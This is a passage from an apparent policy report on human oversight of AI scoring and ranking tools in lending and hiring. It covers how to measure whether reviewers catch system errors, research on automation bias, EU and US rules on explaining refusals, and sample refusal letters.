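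The lender would also make a serious mistake if it based officers' pay and appraisals on how many of their override loans default. About 4.7% of the borrowers it accepts default (40 of 850), while an estimated 40% of the people it refuses would default (60 of 150). If an officer chooses refused applicants well enough that only 20% default, the officer has halved the risk, but that default rate is still about four times the rate for accepted borrowers. It would be fairer to compare override loans with the estimated default rate of applicants with similar scores. A colleague can also read a sample of the officer's reasons without knowing how the loans turned out.

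Some limits on overriding are reasonable. Gaube and colleagues note that human oversight can introduce its own inaccuracies and biases, and an officer with complete freedom might favour acquaintances or people with a similar background. The lender can require a reason for each override, forbid officers to decide on people they know, and compare override rates between groups of applicants. It shouldn't discipline an officer for a single loan that went bad if the officer read the file honestly.

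### Who may suspend the system

Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. For banks and other regulated financial institutions, the Act treats the "monitoring obligation" as fulfilled if they comply with the governance rules of financial services law. The duty to suspend is in the same subparagraph as the duty to monitor, so it is unclear whether this exception covers both, and the lender should assume that it covers only monitoring.

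Gaube and colleagues work through who could do this in a hiring example. Applicants record answers to interview questions on video. Software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants rates each person's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their ratings. The example distributes oversight over three layers:

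| Layer | Person | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Sound quality and transcription errors for each applicant | Ignore the rating and assess the applicant independently |
| Systemic | Technician | Ratings and benchmarks over time, including differences between groups | Warn the others; stop the rating software |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Whether reported problems are fairness issues | Warn the others; stop the software; propose corrections |

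The division makes sense because a hiring manager looking at single files can't see that the software rates a whole group too low. But the manager, who is the first to hear a garbled recording, can't stop the software and has to report the problem and wait. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their template, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. They also mention that overseers may miss errors because there are many applicants and little time. Their example lets overseers decide whether to intervene, so no one has to act on any particular finding.

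An employer that adapts the example could correct this with a few written rules. Under these rules, any recruiter may hold back rejection letters for a day without first giving a reason. The technician must stop the tool if, say, the average rating of applicants with a foreign degree falls by ten points after an update. One named manager decides within that day whether the tool stays off, and only that manager can turn it back on. A day's delay does little harm, because rejected applicants rarely need the news immediately. A lender whose customers are waiting for money would need a shorter deadline.

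### The missing European standard

Providers would like a standard that says when these arrangements are good enough. A provider that follows a European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement the standard covers if the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission announced the first such reference for the AI Act on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión*. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, explains that this standard, EN 18286:2026, concerns the quality management systems required by Article 17. Following it does not create a presumption that a provider meets the requirements for human oversight.

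The numbering of the oversight standard has changed, which can mislead buyers. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), written in February by the German electrical engineering association, describes a single standard, EN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. It was to cover the link with risk management, measures for deployers and the competence overseers need. The AESIA guideline also refers to it under that title. But the draft sent to national members in May, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, has only "Logging" in its title. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, took comments on it until 7 October 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) notice. An employer whose contract requires the vendor to comply with "EN 18229-1" may therefore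 get a record-keeping standard that doesn't cover oversight.

The new draft contains terms, requirements and guidance for human oversight, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* summary. It is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and it isn't specific to any sector, so it probably won't tell employers or lenders how many minutes a CV or loan application needs. It could also be published with known faults, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as a temporary measure to speed up AI standards, that a draft can skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. Comments then go into the next version. Until the Commission recognises a standard on oversight, a provider has to use its own evidence to show that people can oversee its system effectively.

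## Testing whether reviewers catch the system's errors

A loan officer may have ten minutes per case, a working override button and permission to use it, and still sign a refusal that the system wrongly based on another person's debts. There is no European standard yet for checking whether reviewers miss such errors, so the lender has to measure this itself, using two rates. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong recommendations that reviewers overrule, and the wrongful override rate is the share of its correct recommendations that they overrule.

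### The two rates and the break-even point

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. The table compares four groups of reviewers with no review at all.

| Reviewers | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Group A | 30% | 5% | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| Group B | 75% | 0% | 75 | 0 | 25 |
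| Group C | 60% | 5% | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| Group D | 100% | 100% | 100 | 900 | 900 |

Group A does more harm than good. Its wrongful override rate of 5% applies to 900 correct recommendations, so it introduces 45 errors while catching only 30. Group D overrules everything, so it catches every system error but also reverses all 900 correct recommendations. Groups A and B each overrule 75 recommendations, so a manager who looks only at how often reviewers disagree with the system can't tell them apart.

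Review reduces the number of errors only if the catch rate exceeds the wrongful override rate multiplied by the number of correct recommendations for each wrong one. Here the system makes nine correct recommendations for each wrong one, so at a wrongful override rate of 5% the catch rate must exceed 45%.

It is harder for reviewers to reduce the total number of errors when the system is more accurate. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers who wrongly override 5% of the correct ones add 49 errors and can correct at most 20. Reviewers who catch 80% of the 20 errors would have to wrongly override less than about 1.6% of the correct recommendations to reduce the total.

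By the same calculation, the rule from the previous section that requires both reviewers to agree before overruling the system leaves the fewest errors, even though it corrects only 36% of the system's errors. If the system makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, that rule leaves 66 and a single reviewer leaves 85. Letting either reviewer overrule the system leaves 104, which is slightly worse than no review.

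An error count treats all errors as equally serious. Suppose officers review the 150 applications that the lender refuses out of every 1,000, and an error means refusing someone who would repay or lending to someone who would default. The officers lend to 45 of the 90 applicants who would repay and 12 of the 60 who would default, so errors fall from 90 to 57. If a repaid loan earns €600 and a default costs €4,000, the lender gains €27,000 and loses €48,000. It is €21,000 worse off, although 45 more people get loans they can afford. Before testing reviewers, the lender should decide how much weight to give each kind of error.

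### How people respond to wrong advice

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that the wrong suggestions cut inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' share from 82.3% to 45.5%. The lower figures are in effect the shares of AI errors that readers caught, so even the very experienced readers missed more than half.

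*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Washington and Indiana University, is the hiring experiment closest to the employer's process. It covers 1,526 screening decisions by 528 people in the United States, recruited online. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the applicants had similar qualifications, of whom two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who picked three qualified applicants therefore had to choose two from one group and one from the other.

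Wilson and colleagues showed participants simulated AI recommendations with a built-in racial preference. Without AI advice, participants favoured white applicants for high-status jobs in 49% of rounds. When the system recommended only white applicants, that share rose to 90%, and when it recommended only non-white applicants, it fell to 9%. Under a milder bias, modelled on real language models that rank CVs, the system favoured white applicants in about 74% of rounds and participants did so in 75%.

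Doubting the system's recommendations did little to stop participants from following them. Participants who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white applicants for high-status jobs when the system recommended only non-white ones. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference either, although probably few participants were professional recruiters. The results may overstate how well participants reviewed applicants, because Wilson and colleagues excluded the 15% of rounds in which a participant chose the unqualified applicant.

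The experiment measured how far advice moves choices, which isn't quite the same as how often reviewers catch errors. When four applicants are equally good, any choice among them is defensible, and following the system doesn't mean choosing a weaker applicant. The bias only shows up over many rounds. A recruiter who sees one shortlist can't know that the tool would also have recommended the white applicants for the next job, so even an attentive reviewer would miss this kind of fault.

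Professionals behaved differently in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), published in 2024. The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany act as applicants. Each added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received money and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model, a "generic" one that used gender and nationality among its inputs and a "fair" one that left them out.

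They then recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals, who each compared 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. Some professionals had no AI, some had the fair system and some had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

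The professionals followed both systems equally, choosing the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the system rated that person two grades higher. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either system's recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion (rejecting advice because it comes from a machine) rather than automation bias.

The biased advice still affected the professionals' decisions. On their own, they slightly favoured women, but with the generic system, which strongly preferred men, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair system removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans.

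Reviewers who overrule right and wrong recommendations at the same rate will introduce more errors than they correct if the system is right more than half the time. The JRC's professionals may have come close to that, since neither a warning nor a breakdown of each applicant's grade made them more sceptical of the generic system than of the fair one. But what counts as an error here is disputable. The generic model predicted performance better, with an accuracy of about 91% in both sectors compared with about 85% for the fair one, so a professional who overruled it to avoid discriminating may have lost money but acted lawfully.

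Several differences could explain why one group followed the advice so closely and the other hardly at all. The JRC's participants had professional habits to rely on and compared applicants who differed in age, education and income. Participants in the American experiment had four minutes and compared applicants of almost equal merit. The employer's recruiters resemble both groups, so neither rate can be applied to them.

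Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could average accuracy scores and quality ratings together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the system. When people chose between fixed options, as recruiters and loan officers do, the shortfall was 0.27.

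The result depended heavily on whether people or the system performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the system was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the system alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, software detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. In a bird-identification task where the software was also 73% accurate, people alone reached 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the software.

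The individual results varied widely and came mostly from laboratory tasks, so the averages are weak evidence about any one office. But they suggest that the lender should find out how well its officers decide without the score. If the formula predicts repayment better than the officers do, they are unlikely to improve its predictions by second-guessing them. They can still improve the outcome by noticing what the formula can't detect, such as a credit file that belongs to somebody else.

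### Which remedies have worked

Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to the research overview in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that check software for security flaws. Some over-reliance remains, however. In the experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification themselves, then saw advice and could change their answer. The rate of switching to wrong advice was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Neither the JRC nor Wilson and colleagues compared judging first with judging second, so the size of the effect in hiring and lending is still an open question.

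Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the system's confidence made a significant difference on average. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An officer can check "Refused because of a €3,200 debt to a phone company" against one line of the credit file, but "Refused because of weak overall profile" gives them nothing to check and may only make the refusal sound considered.

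In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found only ten in which any participants were told the right answer after each case. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. When participants got explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When participants got both, the combination did better by 0.3, although the range of plausible values includes zero. No experiment gave feedback to only some of its participants, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

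Feedback is hard to provide in these four processes because the organisation often never learns whether a decision was right. When researchers interviewed 13 professionals from the JRC study, they heard complaints about this lack of feedback and requests for better guidance on when to overrule the system. The JRC's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends such guidance and giving reviewers data on their performance and possible biases. The study tested neither measure.

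**Training.** Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test, a sorting exercise that reveals automatic associations between race and status, before they read the CVs. Choices that ran against the stereotype rose by up to 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence at most. The radiologists' results suggest that skill in the task itself helps more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later. A recruiter who sees 200 good recommendations in the first week may learn to agree with the system, so training should probably also include errors from the beginning.

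The same report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if correcting it took extra work, or if they thought well of AI. This supports asking officers for a one-sentence reason both when they agree with the system and when they disagree. The evidence on time pressure is less clear. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, the effect of time pressure on automation bias seems to vary with the task, so giving officers more minutes per file may not by itself raise their catch rate.

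### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, is an influential critic of relying on reviewers. In 2019 he and the Harvard computer scientist Yiling Chen asked online participants to make predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants with the help of a risk score. The participants could not judge how accurate the score or their own predictions were, and they did not rely on the score more when it was more accurate.

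In 2022 Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms used by governments. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. The policies also make flawed tools look acceptable, he argued, because an agency can point to the reviewer whenever somebody questions the tool, which lets the vendor and the agency escape responsibility for it. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

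The JRC's results support his first step, since oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system. Gaube and colleagues agree with part of his second step. They warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no real ability to do so.

Berger and colleagues argue that the evidence is too pessimistic because most experiments gave people no chance to learn. That is plausible, but reviewers in most offices get no feedback either, so the experiments may be closer to real work than Berger and colleagues suggest.

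Defenders of oversight also value it for reasons that a catch rate doesn't measure. *Better Together*, an article on the AI Act, links human oversight to accountability, empathy and non-discrimination. The Berlin research institute HIIG concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. For example, a loan officer may learn from a phone call that an applicant missed payments while in hospital. But an officer who signs 200 refusals a day makes no such calls, so this benefit depends on a kind of review that such a lender doesn't yet have.

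Another reply is that if the employer gave up its ranking tool, recruiters would choose alone, and they have biases too. In the JRC study, German professionals preferred German applicants and Italian professionals preferred Italian ones before any AI was involved. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better on average than people without it. Green's objection is strongest against tools that shouldn't be in use at all, such as a ranking that imitates managers' old prejudices, because no reviewer can fix such a tool one file at a time.

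Green's demand for evidence still holds despite these replies, and the AI Act does not fully meet it. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to show how many errors reviewers catch. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) that outsiders can see only the procedure, such as who received training, and that this is a poor guide to reviewers' ability. He also claims that this ability declines when the system is good. A lender that lists its officers' review as a safeguard in an impact assessment without ever testing it is doing what Green describes.

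### Planting errors in normal work

The lender can test its review by adding cases with known answers to the officers' ordinary queue. The hardest part is finding cases whose answers are really known. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), questions such as fairness in hiring often have no agreed correct outcome, and for now expert testimony may be the only way to prove that automation bias affected a decision. Hindsight does not help much either, because no officer could identify from the files all 90 refused applicants who would have repaid.

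The planted errors should therefore be ones that the file itself reveals:

- a debt that belongs to another person with the same name;
- a loan that the applicant has repaid but the credit file still lists as open;
- an income that the software has read as yearly instead of monthly;
- for the employer, a foreign nursing degree that the parser has left out.

Two experienced officers should decide each case separately, without seeing the score, and the lender should drop any case on which they disagree. The lender also needs files in which the refusal is correct, to measure wrongful overrides. These matter even more in a test, because officers who know that some files contain planted errors may start overruling sound recommendations to be safe.

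AESIA wants deliberate errors kept out of live work to protect real applicants. The lender can address that concern by inventing applicants or by changing old files until they no longer describe a real person. It should also set up its systems so that the planted cases can't trigger letters, payments or credit agency queries. One person outside the lending team keeps a list of the planted cases and removes them from the statistics afterwards.

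A test that plants errors only in files that reviewers open would overstate the share of errors they catch. If recruiters read only a quarter of the files that the ranking tool misjudges, and overrule the tool on 80% of those they read, the process catches 20% of the errors. The employer should add the test applications before the tool ranks them and count any that nobody opens as missed.

Biased recommendations need a different test, because a single file doesn't reveal bias. The employer can give two recruiters the same application with the same low ranking, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and compare how often recruiters override the ranking for each version. Outcome monitoring covers differences in the tool's own rankings.

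A low catch rate doesn't show why reviewers missed the errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a way to isolate automation bias by counting the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then changes their answer to match a wrong output. A simpler version is to hide the score on some planted errors. If officers catch 85 of 100 errors without the score and 62 of 100 with it, the score is making them miss errors they would otherwise catch. If they catch 62 either way, they need training, time or better files.

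### How many cases the test needs

If reviewers' true catch rate is 80%, about 95% of tests with 100 planted errors will measure a rate between roughly 72% and 88%. Halving that margin of 8 percentage points takes four times as many planted errors.

| Planted errors | Margin at a true catch rate of 80% |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points |
| 50 | ±11 points |
| 100 | ±8 points |
| 200 | ±6 points |
| 400 | ±4 points |

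The lender could plant 100 errors and 300 correct refusals over three months. Its five officers handle about 12,600 refusals in that time, so the errors would make up less than 1% of what they read. Reviewing the 400 extra files would take nearly ten working days of one officer's time. If officers wrongly override 5% of the 300 correct refusals, the margin of error on that rate is about 2.5 percentage points.

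These margins assume that the cases are independent. If one officer misses almost everything and the other four are excellent, the result depends on which files each officer receives, so the lender should spread the errors evenly among them. The lender can also make rough comparisons between types of error. If officers catch 18 of 20 cases where the system counted a stranger's debts but only 5 of 20 misread incomes, that is a clear warning about incomes, whereas a difference between 16 and 14 could easily be due to chance.

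### Treating the reviewers fairly

The same arithmetic is a reason not to rate individual officers. An officer who catches 80% of errors in the long run will typically catch between 13 and 19 of 20 planted ones, so two equally good officers can get very different scores. An officer who catches all 20 could still miss about one error in seven in the long run.

The lender should tell staff and their representatives beforehand that it plants cases, roughly how many, and what it will do with the results, but it need not say when. In some countries, employment law may require consultation first. Reports to management should cover the team and the types of error, and nobody's pay or appraisal should depend on the results. The planted cases should count towards an officer's caseload so that the test itself doesn't put officers under pressure.

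Each officer should hear privately, within a few days, which planted errors they missed and where in the file the evidence was. This quick feedback, which real lending can't supply, may be the most valuable part of the exercise. Officers should also be able to contest a "known" answer, because they will sometimes be right, and the lender should then correct the test.

A team that misses most errors may be overworked, badly trained or unable to see the relevant page, so a poor result should lead first to questions for the head of lending.

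### What happens after a failed test

The lender should write down how it will respond to the results before it knows them, or it will be tempted to explain away a bad result. It first needs to estimate how often the system's refusals are based on a faulty file. It can get this estimate from the random sample that a second officer decides without seeing the score. Suppose the estimate is 10%.

Suppose that officers catch 62 of the 100 planted errors and wrongly overrule 15 of the 300 correct refusals, which is 5%. The best estimate is that review reduces errors from 100 to 83 in every 1,000 refusals. But the true catch rate could be as low as 52.5% and the wrongful override rate as high as 7.5%, which would raise errors to 115, so the lender doesn't yet know that its review helps.

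Had officers caught 80 errors and wrongly overruled only six correct refusals, the best estimate would be 38 remaining errors. Even the pessimistic figures would give about 60, so the review clearly passes. A rule could look like this:

| Result | What the lender does |
|---|---|
| Review reduces errors even on the pessimistic figures | Repeats the test every six months and after each change to the model |
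| Review reduces errors only on the best estimate | Plants twice as many cases in the next quarter |
| Review leaves as many errors as before, or more | Changes the caseload, the screen or the training and tests again within six weeks |
| Officers miss more than half of one type of error | Adds a separate check for that type immediately, such as matching dates of birth in the credit file |
| The review fails a second time | The head of lending suspends the system or stops presenting the review as a safeguard |

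From the first failed test until a later one shows that review helps, the lender should not tell refused applicants that a person made the decision. It should treat the refusals as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR and give applicants the rights that follow from that. It should also record the failure in its impact assessment.

The lender can't remove the officers where Article 14 applies, even if the system makes fewer errors without them, but it can narrow their task. If wrongful overrides are the problem, officers could check whether the credit file belongs to the applicant, whether the debts are current and whether the income is right, and have the system rescore the corrected file. They would overrule the formula only when they can name a fact it leaves out. This should reduce wrongful overrides while officers still catch most of the errors they catch now, but the lender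 would have to repeat the test to confirm this.

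## What a rejected applicant is entitled to be told

A refused borrower or a rejected job applicant may have the right to be told that the organisation uses AI, to be given the reasons for the decision and to contest it. Different laws provide these rights, and a person can have one without the others. If a job advertisement says that software ranks applications, an applicant ranked 4,000th knows about the software but not why it ranked her there. A borrower who learns that the lender counted a stranger's debt against her still needs someone who will look at her evidence and can change the decision.

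### Notice that AI is used

Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, an organisation that makes solely automated decisions about people must tell them so, give them meaningful information about the logic and describe the likely consequences. If it collects the data from the person, it must do this when it collects the data. This duty already applies, so the employer's application form should state that software ranks the applications and that most applicants are rejected without a recruiter reading their application.

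The AI Act also requires a notice, which covers more applicants but gives them less information. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, paragraph 11 applies to deployers of Annex III high-risk systems that make or help make decisions about people. Deployers must tell those people that they are subject to the system's use, so an applicant is entitled to the notice even if a recruiter read their file. Paragraph 11 doesn't require reasons or set a time for the notice, but a notice in the rejection letter would come too late for an applicant who wanted to simplify an unusual CV layout.

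Article 26(7) requires an employer to inform workers' representatives, and the workers who will be subject to it, before using a high-risk system at the workplace. If staff apply for promotion through the ranking tool, the employer should tell them and their representatives before using it. Outside applicants are not normally workers, so they have to rely on Article 26(11). Both duties begin on 2 December 2027.

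### The phone contract for €10 a month

The leading judgment on giving reasons is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) rated her as not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, argued that the information was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019.

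D&B had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her even indicated very good credit standing, which did not fit the refusal. The City of Vienna nevertheless declined to enforce the ruling, on the ground that D&B had disclosed enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert, who listed what D&B should hand over:

- the data about CK that it had processed;
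- the mathematical formula;
- the value it gave her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU concluded that this gives a person the right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and why it produced its result. The court reasoned in part that she can't effectively put her case or contest the decision under Article 22 without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must concisely and intelligibly describe the procedure and principles that the company actually applied.

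Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. For example, a borrower who was sent the lender's full scoring formula, with 40 weights, might still not see that she was refused because of one phone debt. The CJEU added that a company cannot avoid the duty by pointing to the complexity of its system.

The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how the company used them. The CJEU also suggested a counterfactual explanation. *Recent Developments in European Consumer Law* describes this as part of what companies must explain, but the judgment only allows the national court to accept it as sufficient. A counterfactual can hide an error. "With €300 more income a month, you would have qualified"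 may be true of a borrower whose file contains a stranger's debt, but it gives her no reason to look for that debt. A lender should therefore also list the main data it used.

A company that regards part of the explanation as a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much she may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. The CJEU ruled out blanket exclusions like the one in Austrian law, which had generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret.

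If the company insists on secrecy, the borrower can check her own data, but only an official or a judge can compare the explanation with the formula. That comparison can take years. The CJEU ruled more than five years after CK had won her first court case, and the Vienna court still had to apply the ruling.

The judgment concerns decisions under Article 22, including scores that lenders follow closely, as in the SCHUFA case. It is less clear whether the same explanation is due when a person made the decision, because Article 15(1)(h) requires it "at least" for automated decisions. But people can always ask for a copy of their personal data, and the CJEU treated the credit profile D&B had generated as something CK could obtain this way. On this reasoning, a job applicant can still ask for her score and rank even if a recruiter read her file before rejecting her. The organisation normally has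 one month to answer.

### What Article 86 adds, and from when

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a person made with the help of a high-risk system. The affected person asks the deployer for an explanation, so a job applicant writes to the employer, not the software company. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to the wording on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the applicant's own view of whether the decision harmed them counts, so an employer can't refuse a request merely because it disagrees.

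The Article 86 right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. An applicant rejected without anyone opening her file would use the GDPR, while one rejected by a recruiter who read his file and saw his rank would use Article 86. The article is likely to matter most in cases like his. *AlgoSoc*'s commentary on Article 86 predicts that the right will have limited effect because the GDPR overshadows it.

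Article 86 sets no deadline and gives no right to a fresh decision. In its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks for guidelines to fill such gaps. It wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons quickly when they refuse to explain. It also argues that the explanation should let people recognise breaches of the Act, such as poor data or missing human oversight, so that they can complain to a market surveillance authority. The CJEU's emphasis on the purpose of an explanation supports this argument. However, Article 86 mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so a deployer could reasonably doubt that it must volunteer evidence of its own breaches.

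Article 86 will probably not help anybody before December 2027. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the Omnibus postponed Article 6, which makes hiring tools high-risk, but not Article 86. An applicant could argue that Article 86 doesn't depend on Article 6 because it refers directly to Annex III, which lists those tools.

Even if the applicant won that argument, the exemption for older systems in Article 111(2), which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, would probably defeat her request. Any tool that rejects somebody before 2 December 2027 was in use before then. It is therefore either not yet high-risk or exempt, so the applicant has no enforceable right under Article 86. She can mention Article 86 in her letter, but she should base the request on the GDPR.

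### The new rights of borrowers

Borrowers have stronger rights under the European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), which covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Article 18(8) applies whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The processing doesn't have to be solely automated, so a lender can't avoid its duties under the article by having an officer sign each refusal.

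The borrower may request human intervention, which the directive breaks down into:

- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- the chance to express her own point of view;
- a review of both the assessment and the decision.

The lender must tell her that she has this right. If it refuses the loan, it must tell her without delay and, where relevant, refer her to debt advice. If it used automated processing, it must also tell her so, and inform her of her right to human assessment and how to contest the decision.

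The explanation can also reveal that the lender used data unlawfully. Lenders may not use health or other sensitive data in the assessment, treat social networks as an outside source, or rely exclusively on credit history. A borrower who learns that a diagnosis lowered her score has a much stronger complaint than one who knows only that she scored 548. The review does not guarantee a loan, because the lender may lend only if the assessment indicates that she is likely to meet her obligations.

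Member states had to adopt their implementing laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023). A directive takes effect through national law, so a lender has to find the act in each country where it lends and check its start date, its rules for pending applications and any deadline for the review. If a country is late, a borrower generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private bank, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. In the meantime she still has her GDPR rights, but the lender may argue that a person made the decision.

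### Reasons for refusal in US credit law

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a formula made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must generally send an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that she did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

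If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency, disclose the score it used and explain how to dispute errors in the report.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In 2023 it added that a lender may not simply tick the closest item on the sample form if that item isn't the real reason. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the status of both circulars before citing them. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B and does not depend on the circulars.

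An American borrower receives the reasons, or an offer of them, with the refusal, while the EU directive requires the full explanation only on request. But US credit law gives her no general right to have a person reconsider her application. Federal law also doesn't generally require employers to give reasons for rejecting someone, so applicants such as Derek Mobley may have to sue to learn how software rated them.

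### Two letters to a refused borrower

The first letter is inadequate under both the EU rules and Regulation B.

> Dear Ms Novak,
>
> After careful consideration, we regret that we cannot offer you a loan. Our decision is based on our lending criteria and your overall credit profile, which we assess with an advanced model that takes more than 200 factors into account. For reasons of confidentiality, we cannot provide further details. You are welcome to apply again in six months.

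Ms Novak can't tell which data counted against her or whether they are correct. "Careful consideration" is misleading if nobody examined her file, and the lender can't use confidentiality to withhold all explanation. The letter doesn't mention her right to a human review, and the same entry in her file may lead to another refusal in six months.

An adequate letter could read as follows.

> Dear Ms Novak, we have refused your application of 3 March for a loan of €8,000 over four years. A computer program calculated a credit score of 548 from your application and your file at the credit agency named below. We refuse applications below 570, and no member of staff assessed yours. Your score was lowered most by an unpaid debt of €3,200 to a phone company, which is listed in your file, by repayments of €640 a month on other loans from an income of €2,100, and by two late credit card payments in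 the past year. Without the phone debt, your score would have been 581 and we would not have refused your application. If the debt is not yours, or if you have paid it, you can send us any evidence you have, and we will correct our records and calculate the score again. You can also ask a loan officer to reassess your application and tell the officer anything you think we should know. The officer can approve a loan even if the score stays below 570. You can call or write to the address below, and you will have an answer within ten working days. You can also request a copy of the data we used and complain to the data protection authority. The enclosed sheet lists free debt advice services.

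The directive lets the lender withhold the detailed explanation until Ms Novak asks for it. Sending it with the refusal saves her from having to write for it, and she may spot the wrong debt at once. The lender has to calculate the figure of 581 by running the formula again without the debt, because a plausible-sounding estimate could mislead her. A lender that regards its cut-off as a trade secret could omit both scores and still tell her that the phone debt made the difference. The offer of a reassessment is honest only if the officer has the time and authority to approve the loan.

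### A reply to a rejected job applicant

Reasons are harder to give in hiring because an applicant's result depends on the other applicants. For example, a nurse with a foreign degree asks an employer why it rejected her. The employer's recruiters had read the top 1,000 files and invited 500 people.

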